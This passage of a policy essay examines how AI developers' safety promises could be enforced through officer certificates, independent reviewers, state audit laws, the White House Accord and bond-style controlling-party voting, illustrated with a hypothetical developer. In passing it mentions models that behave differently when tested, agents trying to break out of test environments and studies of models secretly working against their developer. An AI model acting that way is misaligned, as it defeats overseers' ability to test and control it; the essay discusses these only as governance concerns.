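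The comparison with accounting is reasonable as far as incentives go, but it fails on standards. A finance chief certifying that accounts are fair can check them against a large body of accounting standards, but nobody has written comparable standards for deciding whether a model is safe to release. If officers faced prison over such a vague question, honest ones might refuse to sign, and the job might go to people who worried less. Personal penalties are easier to defend when officers certify plain facts, such as whether testers received a model before its release.

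California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have made developers send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer would have had to describe how they verified compliance and what materials they reviewed. An earlier draft required certification under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that requirement after protests from the industry.

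Neither SB 53, which California adopted a year later, nor the EU's Code of Practice seems to require an officer to sign a compliance certificate. SB 53 penalises misleading statements about compliance unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. According to Kodama and Chen, it also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is the closest thing in American AI law to a regular report on models that the public never sees. But a developer can report its assessment of a risk without stating that it has kept its promises.

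Officers of developers that sell shares to the public already sign certificates that could cover safety. Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to a company's whole annual report, including the non-financial parts. If such a developer wrote in its report that it had followed its safety framework, its chief executive and finance chief would have to certify that they knew of no material falsehood in that claim. The claim would have to matter to investors, though, and the developer could avoid having it certified by describing the framework without claiming to have followed it.

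### What an officer can know

Developers could object that an officer who certified a model as harmless would be guessing. Their own researchers often discover a model's abilities months after its release, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

This argument is right, but it is mainly about how certificates are worded. No OpenAI officer could have certified in June 2026 that the company's agents would stay inside their test environment, but an officer could have certified whether and when anyone had tried to break out of it, and whether they had succeeded. Certificates are suitable for promises about what the company has done, rather than predictions about its models. They therefore leave out what people care about most, which is whether the model is safe, since a developer can run every promised test and still release something dangerous.

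Officers may also not know what their own companies have done. Suppose news of a breach has to pass from an engineer through four managers to reach the chief executive, and each manager passes it on 90 percent of the time. The chief executive will hear about it only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If the signatories question some engineers directly, they avoid most of that loss. They can also compare the answers with the company's computing records, which should show a large training run even if nobody mentions it.

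### When signing becomes routine

A more troubling objection is that officers will soon sign without thinking. Thousands of listed companies attach the section 302 certificate to their reports every quarter, and the SEC prescribes its exact wording, so an officer who spent weeks on the evaluation files the same text as one who spent five minutes. Signing also becomes routine when a company keeps its promises. If Wexcombe breaks a promise in one quarter out of 20, an honest officer will sign 19 clean certificates, and by the tenth she may have stopped expecting to find anything.

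An officer can't copy last quarter's answer if the certificate requires her to fill in the number of training runs, the dates of checks and the names of the people she questioned. The Trustee can also ask for evidence behind some of the answers, without saying in advance which ones. If a certificate has ten answers and the Trustee checks two at random each quarter, it has a 59 percent chance of checking an answer that stays false all year (1 − 0.8⁴). That chance is too low to rely on, but it may make signatories more careful.

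Lawyers will also try to make every answer as safe and vague as possible, and the company might have a junior employee sign so that it can blame them if the certificate proves false. Requiring the chief executive to sign prevents the company from shifting blame this way, but it only partly solves the problem of vague answers, because the chief executive will have the best lawyers to help draft them.

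### Wexcombe's certificate

The proposed certificate below takes parts from all four regimes, and its figures are invented. Wexcombe would send it to the Trustee and the Enforcers with each quarterly list. Before releasing a model, Wexcombe would send a shorter version covering that model.

> For the quarter from 1 October to 31 December:
>
> 1. The attached list names every model that Wexcombe tested, released or used internally, and every training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations, including runs that Wexcombe stopped or deleted. There were ___ such runs.
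> 2. Wexcombe gave the Testers every new model at least 45 days before release. It released no model above the Cyber Threshold without the finding its agreement requires.
> 3. Before signing, we obtained written answers from the head of every team that trains or runs models. We compared the list with Wexcombe's computing records and could not account for ___ percent of its computing time. We also questioned five engineers whom the Trustee chose.
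> 4. On ___, a member of staff tried to start a large training run without listing it. Wexcombe's systems did / did not detect this.
> 5. We know of no breach of Wexcombe's promises during the quarter, including any that it has corrected or still has time to correct, except: ______. (Write "none" if there are none.)
> 6. If we learn that anything here was wrong, we will correct it in writing within five working days.
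>
> Signed and dated by the Chief Executive and the Head of Safety.

Items 1 and 2 are statements of fact, item 3 supports the statement of knowledge in item 5, and item 4 tests a control. Item 5 follows the Trust Indenture Act in disregarding cure periods. Unlike the Facebook order, it also covers breaches that Wexcombe has already corrected.

Wexcombe is meant to use the space for exceptions. Suppose the Testers received one model 43 days before its release instead of 45. If Wexcombe lists this under item 5, it has still broken a promise, but it hasn't also signed a false certificate. The Trustee should be more lenient about a breach that Wexcombe reported than about one it concealed, because otherwise the officers will have little reason to write anything except "none". A certificate with a few small exceptions may deserve more trust than a long series of certificates without any.

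The agreement between Wexcombe and the Trustee doesn't bind the two signatories personally, so Wexcombe should write a penalty into their employment contracts. Each signatory would repay that year's bonus if a certificate was materially false and the inquiries in item 3 would have revealed it. They would owe nothing if they had made those inquiries properly and someone had deceived them. This is more lenient than section 304, but Wexcombe needs terms that someone will accept.

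If the two officers had signed this certificate in January, the Trustee would have more evidence in February. The deleted run should have appeared under item 1 whether it failed or not, so Wexcombe's explanation would no longer excuse leaving it out. The Trustee could then read the team head's written answer. If he reported the run, the officers signed a statement they had reason to know was false. If he denied that it existed, the Trustee knows whom to interview first. If Wexcombe can't produce an answer from him, the officers never made the inquiry they certified.

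## Outside review of what the officers certify

So far, everything the Trustee knows about the deleted run comes from people who work for Wexcombe. If the team head says he reported the run and the chief executive denies it, the Trustee needs an outsider who can read the computing logs and question them both.

That outsider, a reviewer, has a narrower job than a trustee. A reviewer establishes facts and gives an opinion on them, for example that January's list left out a model. The trustee has the right to act on the opinion, for example by suing. Bondholders rely on both roles. The company's auditor checks the accounts and sometimes writes to lenders about whether the audit found any breach of the financial covenants. The trustee, unlike the auditor, can demand the lenders' money back, but it usually couldn't audit the accounts itself.

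AI developers have started to accept outside reviewers even without trustees. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic Risk Report that dealt with automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, readers couldn't have checked this properly because the report only summarised the survey and other internal evidence. METR could publish its opinion, but it had no right to make Anthropic redo the survey or change the report.

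### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that developers hire outsiders to check whether the developers follow their own frameworks. The paper distinguishes this from reviewing whether a framework is good enough to control the risks. A trustee mostly needs the compliance check, because the trustee enforces the developer's promises as written.

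The proposal compares six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of checking compliance and guarding secrets, but know little about the most advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review. The researchers therefore suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator. They also consider law firms, partly because legal privilege can keep a law firm's findings confidential. For a trustee, this confidentiality would be a serious drawback, because Wexcombe could refuse to hand over a report by its own lawyers.

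Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

- Structural evidence shows how a company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts and board minutes.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how the company puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, reading their messages and watching them work.
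- Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the models themselves.

Signed statements by management are classed in the structural tier, which is easy to collect but gives limited assurance. A reviewer who read only Wexcombe's certificates and board minutes would therefore learn little that the Trustee didn't already know. To find a model that Wexcombe had left off its list, the reviewer would probably need interviews and logs.

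The reviewer also needs something specific to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each vague commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". For example, if a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model, the controls might include a quarterly review of the threats and two named people who monitor the safety case. The reviewer then tests a random selection. This makes the review less subjective, but the company, or a firm it hires, would design the controls and could choose ones that are easy to pass.

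In the least demanding version of the proposal, an accounting firm would read structural documents whenever the company chose to invite it, and the company would tell the public only that a review had happened. In the most demanding version, the reviewer would use all four tiers every year. The company would publish a summary, share more detail with selected customers, industry bodies and government, and delay certain releases until it complied in "key areas". But the company would define those areas and could ignore findings it disagreed with, and nobody outside it could insist on a delay.

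The researchers acknowledge that reviews take up managers' time and money, and that a careless or dishonest reviewer could leak secrets. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers may also clear a company that has broken its promises, or accuse one that hasn't. Some commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them. A review could also create legal trouble for a company by showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing, though for the public, exposing such failures is part of the purpose of a review.

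Employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a successful release. A dispute at OpenAI suggests that some do fear retaliation. The company dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

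Homewood and colleagues think established audit practices can reduce all these risks. That seems reasonable for leaks and costs, since banks and defence companies manage both. It is less convincing for vague promises, which a better audit can't make clearer.

### How much assurance a finding of breach needs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. They describe this as the peak of current practice. METR worked in roughly this way on Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025. Anthropic supplied the internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees that METR used.

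At AAL-2, auditors see more private information than at AAL-1, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they monitor the company continuously and can rule out any material deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unachievable for now.

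These levels describe confidence in an audit, so applying them to a breach of contract is an inference. The level required depends on the promise. An AAL-1 audit of one model could establish that Wexcombe gave it to the Testers 43 days before release instead of 45, but it might miss a model that nobody had mentioned. Showing that Wexcombe's list was false would therefore generally require at least AAL-2, because the auditors would then look at computing and internal use throughout the company.

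To establish that Wexcombe has kept all its promises, an auditor would have to rule out everything it might have hidden, which requires AAL-4. The Trustee should therefore treat a clean AAL-2 report as a failure to find a breach. (The earlier calculation that made clean reports look so reliable assumed that a reviewer catches 90 percent of breaches, which is optimistic if the company is hiding them.)

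Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, which may happen within days or weeks. An audit that Wexcombe passed in March would be weak evidence about a model it released in June.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of safety frameworks. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies its main duties to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor to audit its compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports that the law also sets standards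 for auditors' expertise and bars financial conflicts of interest.

Accounts differ on whether the state will see the full reports. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive them in full, while the public will receive redacted summaries. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, both the state and the public will receive summarised and redacted reports. The difference matters because the material a developer removes may contain the evidence of a breach.

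The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Nobody else can enforce the law, and legislators amended the bill to make clear that private citizens can't sue under it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Illinois therefore connects a reviewer to an official who can act, but the public again depends on that official choosing to do so.

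OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the audits. TechNet represents the industry that would have to pay for the audits, but its point about standards is good, and Didech's reply doesn't address it.

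California chose a voluntary approach in two bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as law from 9 September, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law appears to require a developer to order a review or send the findings to anyone. The registry might still help a trustee find a reviewer, since it would list auditors who had agreed to meet the state's standards.

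A Senate Rules Committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), Fathom's chief executive also argues for a federal version, the FRONTIER Act. The Act would license organisations to judge whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Because these organisations would check more than compliance, they could expose a promise that was too weak even if the developer had kept it.

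### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of oversight. Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the controls work. An independent board committee will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

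Listed companies handle financial audits in a similar way, with the auditor reporting to a committee of directors. But a listed company must also publish its auditor's opinion, whereas the Accord doesn't promise the findings to anyone outside the company or give outsiders a right to act on them. The document says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If a trustee applies the same standards to several developers, someone other than the developers should therefore write those standards.

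### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. Since October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

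Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison works for access, but a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

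OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is what a trustee would most need to know.

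Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Under such terms, if Wexcombe's engineer told a reviewer about the unlisted model, Wexcombe could keep her account out of the report by refusing to confirm it, until the reviewer found other proof.

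| Arrangement | Status | Who outside receives the findings | Who outside gains power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits compulsory from January 2028 | The state; the public gets a redacted summary | Attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; reviews voluntary | No recipient mentioned | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody |
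| METR at Anthropic | Began by October 2026 | The public, apart from redactions | Nobody |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Agreed November 2026 | The public, in part | Nobody |

If METR published evidence that Anthropic had broken its compliance framework, California's attorney general could use that evidence to enforce SB 53 under existing powers.

### Who chooses the reviewer

The developer chooses the reviewer under the Illinois law, the Accord and the agreements with embedded evaluators. This would be a problem even if every candidate were honest. Suppose that each reviewer misses a particular breach 10 percent of the time. If Wexcombe could privately commission five reviews and publish only the most favourable, it would get a clean report about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵, if the reviewers err independently). Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies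 from shopping for favourable auditors. Letting the trustee choose the reviewer would solve the problem more simply.

Payment is another source of pressure, because reviewers want to keep large clients. Anthropic will pay directly for embedded evaluation by Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Some of these evaluators may compete with Accenture for the work, but a firm that helps sell Claude has an obvious reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

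METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it still depends on developers to give it access to their models and free use of them, since an evaluator can't do much without access.

As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter rules on accreditation. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, but they propose restrictions on their own trade, including compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

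Developers reasonably want to protect their secrets, but this gives them a way to control the findings. CNA reports that evaluators and developers have clashed over information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A company can record which files a reviewer opens, keep the most sensitive ones in a guarded room, or show them to only a few members of the review team. These precautions limit leaks without changing the reviewer's conclusions, but redactions may remove the evidence for those conclusions.

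Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a shorter version. A trustee with a duty of confidentiality could also receive the full report. The trustee would then have the evidence it needed to sue, without the developer's secrets becoming public.

### Wexcombe's reviewer

The Testers measure Wexcombe's models, but nobody independent yet checks the rest of what its officers certify. The following terms would fill that gap.

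> Each year, the Trustee will appoint a Reviewer to check whether the officers' certificates were true. It may also appoint one for any inquiry. Wexcombe may object to a candidate only because of a conflict of interest or poor security, and the expert named in the schedule will decide any objection within 14 days. The fund will pay the Reviewer, whose fee may not depend on the findings. The Reviewer may take no other money from Wexcombe during the work or for two years before and after it. No Tester may serve as Reviewer. The Reviewer may read computing logs and internal messages, and may question staff without a manager present. Wexcombe will not punish anyone for an honest answer. The Reviewer will mark each statement in a certificate as true, false or impossible to confirm, and will list anything that Wexcombe declined to show. The Reviewer will send a draft to Wexcombe and the Trustee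 at the same time. Wexcombe will have ten working days to point out factual errors, and the Reviewer will decide whether to correct them. The Reviewer will then send the full report to the Trustee, the Enforcers and Wexcombe, which may not redact it or withhold it as legally privileged. Within 30 days, the Reviewer will publish a summary that leaves out only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

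Clause 2 excludes the Testers because the certificate covers some of their own work, including whether they received each model on time. Under clause 5, the Trustee can compare the draft with the final report, so it will notice if the Reviewer softens a finding after hearing from Wexcombe. If the annual review cost $500,000 (an invented figure), the Trustee's average spending would rise from about $2 million to $2.5 million a year. Wexcombe's duty to refill the fund would easily cover that.

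Suppose the officers did sign a certificate in January, and the Trustee appoints a Reviewer to investigate the deleted run. The logs show staff were still using the model in December, six weeks after Wexcombe says the run failed, so the Reviewer marks the list as false. Two engineers remember telling the team head about the model, but he doesn't remember the conversation, and no message shows that the news reached the chief executive. The Reviewer therefore marks the officers' claim that they knew of no breach as impossible to confirm. The Trustee can now allege in writing that Wexcombe broke its promise to publish a complete list, but it can't yet accuse either officer of lying.

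## The controlling party: who may direct, waive or stop enforcement

Suppose the Trustee tells Wexcombe that it will sue over January's list, and Wexcombe offers to publish a corrected list and add $5 million to the fund if the Trustee drops the matter. The Trustee would like to accept, but the university institute wants a judgment, and the agreement doesn't specify whose view prevails. A bond indenture would settle this by giving a controlling party the power to direct the trustee, waive a breach or stop enforcement.

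### Control by majority vote

In most bonds, the controlling party is a majority of the holders, counted by how much the company owes them. Unless the indenture excludes these powers, section 316 of the Trust Indenture Act lets this majority choose the "time, method, and place" of any lawsuit the trustee brings and waive a past default for everyone. The Act also allows an indenture to let holders of 75 percent of the debt postpone an interest payment for up to three years. The law firm Kramer Levin says indentures outside the Act routinely give the majority the same control over the trustee, and it was surprised at how few cases explore the limits of that control.

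A smaller group, typically holders of 25 percent, can start enforcement by giving notice of a default and calling in the debt, as the funds tried to do with UnitedHealth. A "no-action clause" stops other holders from suing alone. Like the mortgage investors, a holder must first get holders of 25 percent to ask the trustee to sue and offer it an indemnity. The retired teacher would need 12,499 other people with holdings like hers to reach that threshold. She would usually have to wait 60 days as well, and she couldn't sue if a majority had told the trustee not to.

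Votes are proportional to what the company owes each holder because holders share any gain or loss in that proportion. If a waiver changes the total value of the bonds by *V*, someone who holds a fraction *s* of them gains *sV*. This has the same sign for every holder, so a waiver that is good for the majority is also good for the teacher. The argument fails if a voter also gains *t* from the outcome in some other way, because she will then vote for whatever makes *sV* + *t* largest. For example, a company that bought its own bonds could vote to forgive itself. Section 316 therefore excludes from the vote any bonds that belong to the company, to anyone who controls it or to anyone it controls.

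Under section 316(b), the majority can't waive a holder's right to principal and interest, or her right to sue for them once they are due, without her consent. There are narrow exceptions, such as the postponed interest. Congress worried in 1939 that insiders would use majority votes to cut what companies owed to small holders. Section 316(b) doesn't protect covenants, so if the shipping company pledged its fleet in breach of one, the majority could forgive the breach over the teacher's objection. This difference makes some sense, because a covenant protects all the holders at once, and if each of them had a veto, one could demand money for her consent. Courts have read section 316(b) narrowly. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that it protects only the legal right to payment, not the practical chance of getting paid.

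A safety commitment consists entirely of covenants, so if a developer copied an ordinary indenture, the controlling party could waive any breach, including the release of a dangerous model.

### Controlling classes and bond insurers

Voting is more complicated in securitisations because losses fall first on the junior classes of investors instead of being shared in proportion. The contract names one "controlling class" to direct the trustee or the firm that handles bad loans. This is usually the most senior class in deals backed by corporate debt, but in deals backed by commercial mortgages it is usually the most junior class that still has a substantial part of its value.

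The choice of controlling class can change the outcome. Suppose a pool of loans would sell for $80 million today and owes $70 million to a senior class and $30 million to a junior one. If the trustee sells now, the senior class gets its $70 million and the junior class gets $10 million. If it waits, the loans are equally likely to pay in full or to fetch only $40 million. On average, waiting gives the senior class $55 million and the junior class $15 million. A junior controlling class would therefore choose to wait, although this costs the two classes together $10 million on average.

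Some securitisations had a bond insurer, which guaranteed payments to a class for a fee. The contract usually let the insurer cast that class's votes as long as it honoured the guarantee. As with majority voting, this gave the decision to those who would bear the loss if it was a bad one.

### Windstream and Aurelius

A dispute over the American telecoms company Windstream shows why a voter's other interests matter. In 2013, Windstream issued $700 million of notes (a kind of bond) and promised not to sell property and lease it back, except on certain conditions. In 2015, its subsidiaries transferred their copper and fibre networks to a new property company and kept using them. Windstream's parent company signed the lease, and the subsidiaries supplied the rent, about $654 million a year. Its former general counsel admitted at trial that one reason for this arrangement was to avoid "a clear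 violation" of the promise.

In September 2017, a hedge fund called Aurelius, which held more than 25 percent of the notes, gave notice of default. The next month, it directed the trustee, U.S. Bank, to sue.

Windstream responded with a plan "to neutralize Aurelius" by creating new voters. It offered investors in its other bonds new notes of the kind Aurelius held, and asked them to waive the default. Holders of about $699 million of notes, a majority, agreed. But more than three-quarters of those votes came from the new notes, and holders of less than 30 percent of the original notes by value had voted for the waiver.

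In *U.S. Bank National Association v. Windstream Services, LLC* (2019), Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Aurelius. He found that the subsidiaries were in substance leasing the networks, regardless of who had signed the lease. He also found that the new votes didn't count, partly because the exchange had raised Windstream's debt by about $40 million, which the indenture didn't allow. He ordered Windstream to pay about $310 million plus interest, and it filed for bankruptcy ten days later. Furman did not decide whether a company could outvote a hostile holder in this way if it did the exchange properly.

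Windstream ordered the trustee to validate the new notes, while Aurelius told it not to. The trustee validated them, signed the waiver subject to any court ruling that it was invalid, and continued the lawsuit. Windstream then claimed that the trustee had broken its contract by continuing the suit. Judge Furman rejected this claim because the trustee was caught "between a rock and a hard place" and had acted in good faith.

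Windstream's chief executive accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation", as quoted in Law360's *Windstream Files Ch. 11 Following $310 Million Judgment* (2019). He believed the fund had bought credit default swaps, which pay out if a company defaults. Lawyers call a bondholder "net short" if it would gain more on its swaps from a default than it would lose on its bonds. If a fund holds bonds with a face value of *B* and swaps covering *N*, and the bonds are worth a fraction *R* of their face value after a default, the fund gains (*N* − *B*)(1 − *R*), ignoring what it paid for the bonds and swaps. For example, a fund with $300 million of bonds and $800 million of swaps would gain $300 million if the bonds were worth 40 cents on the dollar after the default.

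Before the bankruptcy, Aurelius blamed Windstream for "playing fast and loose with its noteholders" and for failing to settle, but didn't mention swaps (*Aurelius Responds to Windstream's Statement Regarding Court Decision*, 2019). Buccola, Mah and Zhang defend the fund more fully in *The Myth of Creditor Sabotage*. They argue that sabotage works only if the company can't find cash, and that if cash would save a viable company, somebody else can profit by supplying it. That could be an investor who had sold the swaps, another creditor or a lender in bankruptcy. They think Aurelius was instead collecting a "breach tax" by buying notes at a discount and demanding their full value. If it had paid 80 cents on the dollar for $300 million of notes, it would have made $60 million without any bankruptcy.

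Buccola and colleagues admit that they haven't seen Aurelius's books, and Buccola once represented the fund. But betting on a default was also riskier than Aurelius's accusers suggest. Jones Day (2019) reports that a committee that rules on swaps decided that Windstream's failure to pay the accelerated debt in 2017 didn't trigger a payout. To profit from swaps, a fund would have needed ones still in force when Windstream went bankrupt in 2019.

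Credit Slips' *CDS Strikes Again (Aurelius and Windstream)* (2019) criticises the ruling itself. It argues that the indenture's plain words didn't cover the lease, and that the court therefore gave Aurelius protection that earlier holders hadn't been "savvy enough to negotiate".

Nobody outside Aurelius can say which account of its motives is right, and the court didn't need to know. Windstream argued that the fund had "unclean hands", but Furman called this close to frivolous and held that alleged misconduct outside the contract was no defence. Parties who want to exclude voters with the wrong motives have to write that into the contract. Cahill's *Indenture Restrictions Applicable to "Net Short" Investors and Related Provisions* (2019) describes how companies and their private-equity owners soon tried to do so. Milbank discusses similar loan terms, which take votes away from lenders who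 are betting against the borrower.

The Windstream case supports letting self-interested people report suspected breaches of a safety commitment. On the judge's reading, Windstream had been in breach for more than two years before Aurelius gave notice, and the fund acted because it expected to make money. But an enforcer seeking profit has no reason to consider how enforcement might harm others, so someone without a stake should decide when to stop.

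### Who could control a safety commitment

Wexcombe owes the public no money, so no register shows anyone's share *s*. Any controller would vote mainly on *t*, its other interests.

Investors in Wexcombe have a lot of money at risk, but they can lose only what they invested. Suppose Wexcombe is worth $20 billion, and breaking a promise would earn it $300 million but carry a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The investors' expected loss is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million. They would waive the breach for an expected gain of $100 million, even though the expected harm to everyone is $1 billion.

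An insurer that covered Wexcombe's liability would resemble a bond insurer only in part. If its policy paid at most $200 million and an attack cost $10 billion, the insurer would bear only 2 percent of the loss. It could also protect itself by raising the premium.

Employees see more than any outsider and can already exert control, as OpenAI's staff did over Sam Altman's dismissal and Anthropic's staff might over the company's trust. However, employees often own shares, and their employer decides their promotions.

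Members of a panel drawn by lot, like a jury, have no shares or careers to protect. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, when 99 randomly chosen citizens heard experts over several weekends and made recommendations. They were advising on a question of values, but a panel judging the quality of a cyber safeguard would depend heavily on whoever explained it.

The table compares the candidates. Its entries are judgements, not findings.

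| Controller | Incentives | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public official | Re-election, reputation, other cases | Little without staff or subpoenas | High | Lobbying, or a successor who doesn't care |
| Investors | Company's value | Good on finances | Low | They already share the company's interest |
| Large customers | Safe and cheap service | Fair on the product | Speak only for themselves | Discounts |
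| Insurers | Losses up to the policy limit | Good if they inspect | Low | Competition for premiums |
| Employees | Jobs, shares, conscience | Best | Moderate | Bonuses and fear of dismissal |
| Civil-society panel | Mission and donors | Varies widely | Depends on who picks the members | Funding, or friendly appointments |
| Citizens' panel | Almost no personal stake | Little at first | High | Whoever presents the evidence |

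The candidates who know most also tend to gain most from a quiet waiver, while those without a financial stake need someone else to find the facts. This favours having the Trustee and its Reviewer establish what happened and letting people without a financial stake decide whether to forgive it.

### One vote with three results

Even if everyone agreed on who should vote, they would still have to decide how much each vote counts. Suppose five groups vote on Wexcombe's offer. They can accept it and waive the breach, hold out for a settlement in which outsiders check every training run for two years, or sue. The figures are invented. "Money" means shares for investors and staff, cover for the insurer, and yearly spending for the two customers.

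| Voter | Choice | Money | Seats | People it speaks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Waive | $900 million | 1 | 0 |
| Insurer | Settle | $200 million | 1 | 0 |
| Employees | Settle | $150 million | 1 | 2,000 |
| Bank that uses the model | Settle | $50 million | 1 | 1 million |
| Hospital group | Sue | $20 million | 1 | 4 million |
| **Winner** | | **Waive, 68%** | **Settle, 3 of 5** | **Sue, 80%** |

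Voters' preferences are the same in every column, but each way of allotting votes produces a different winner. Small changes to the rules also matter. If the agreement excluded anyone who owned part of Wexcombe, as section 316 excludes a borrower's controlling owners, the investors and employees would lose their votes. Voting by money would then favour a settlement by 93 percent.

Counting people comes closest to the logic of a bond, because it gives votes to those who would bear the loss. But the hospital group's patients never chose it to speak for them, and people who aren't connected with any of the five voters aren't counted. The method is also easy to manipulate. If Wexcombe persuaded a phone company with 10 million customers to join and vote for the waiver, the waiver would win with two-thirds of the votes. Windstream tried much the same thing with its new notes.

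No allocation of control is clearly right, so it is safer to limit what the controlling party can do than to rely on choosing the perfect allocation.

### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI has divided control between a charity and public officials. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation holds special Class N shares and alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The company's charter also restricts changes that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder's rights, according to OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to the California Attorney General.

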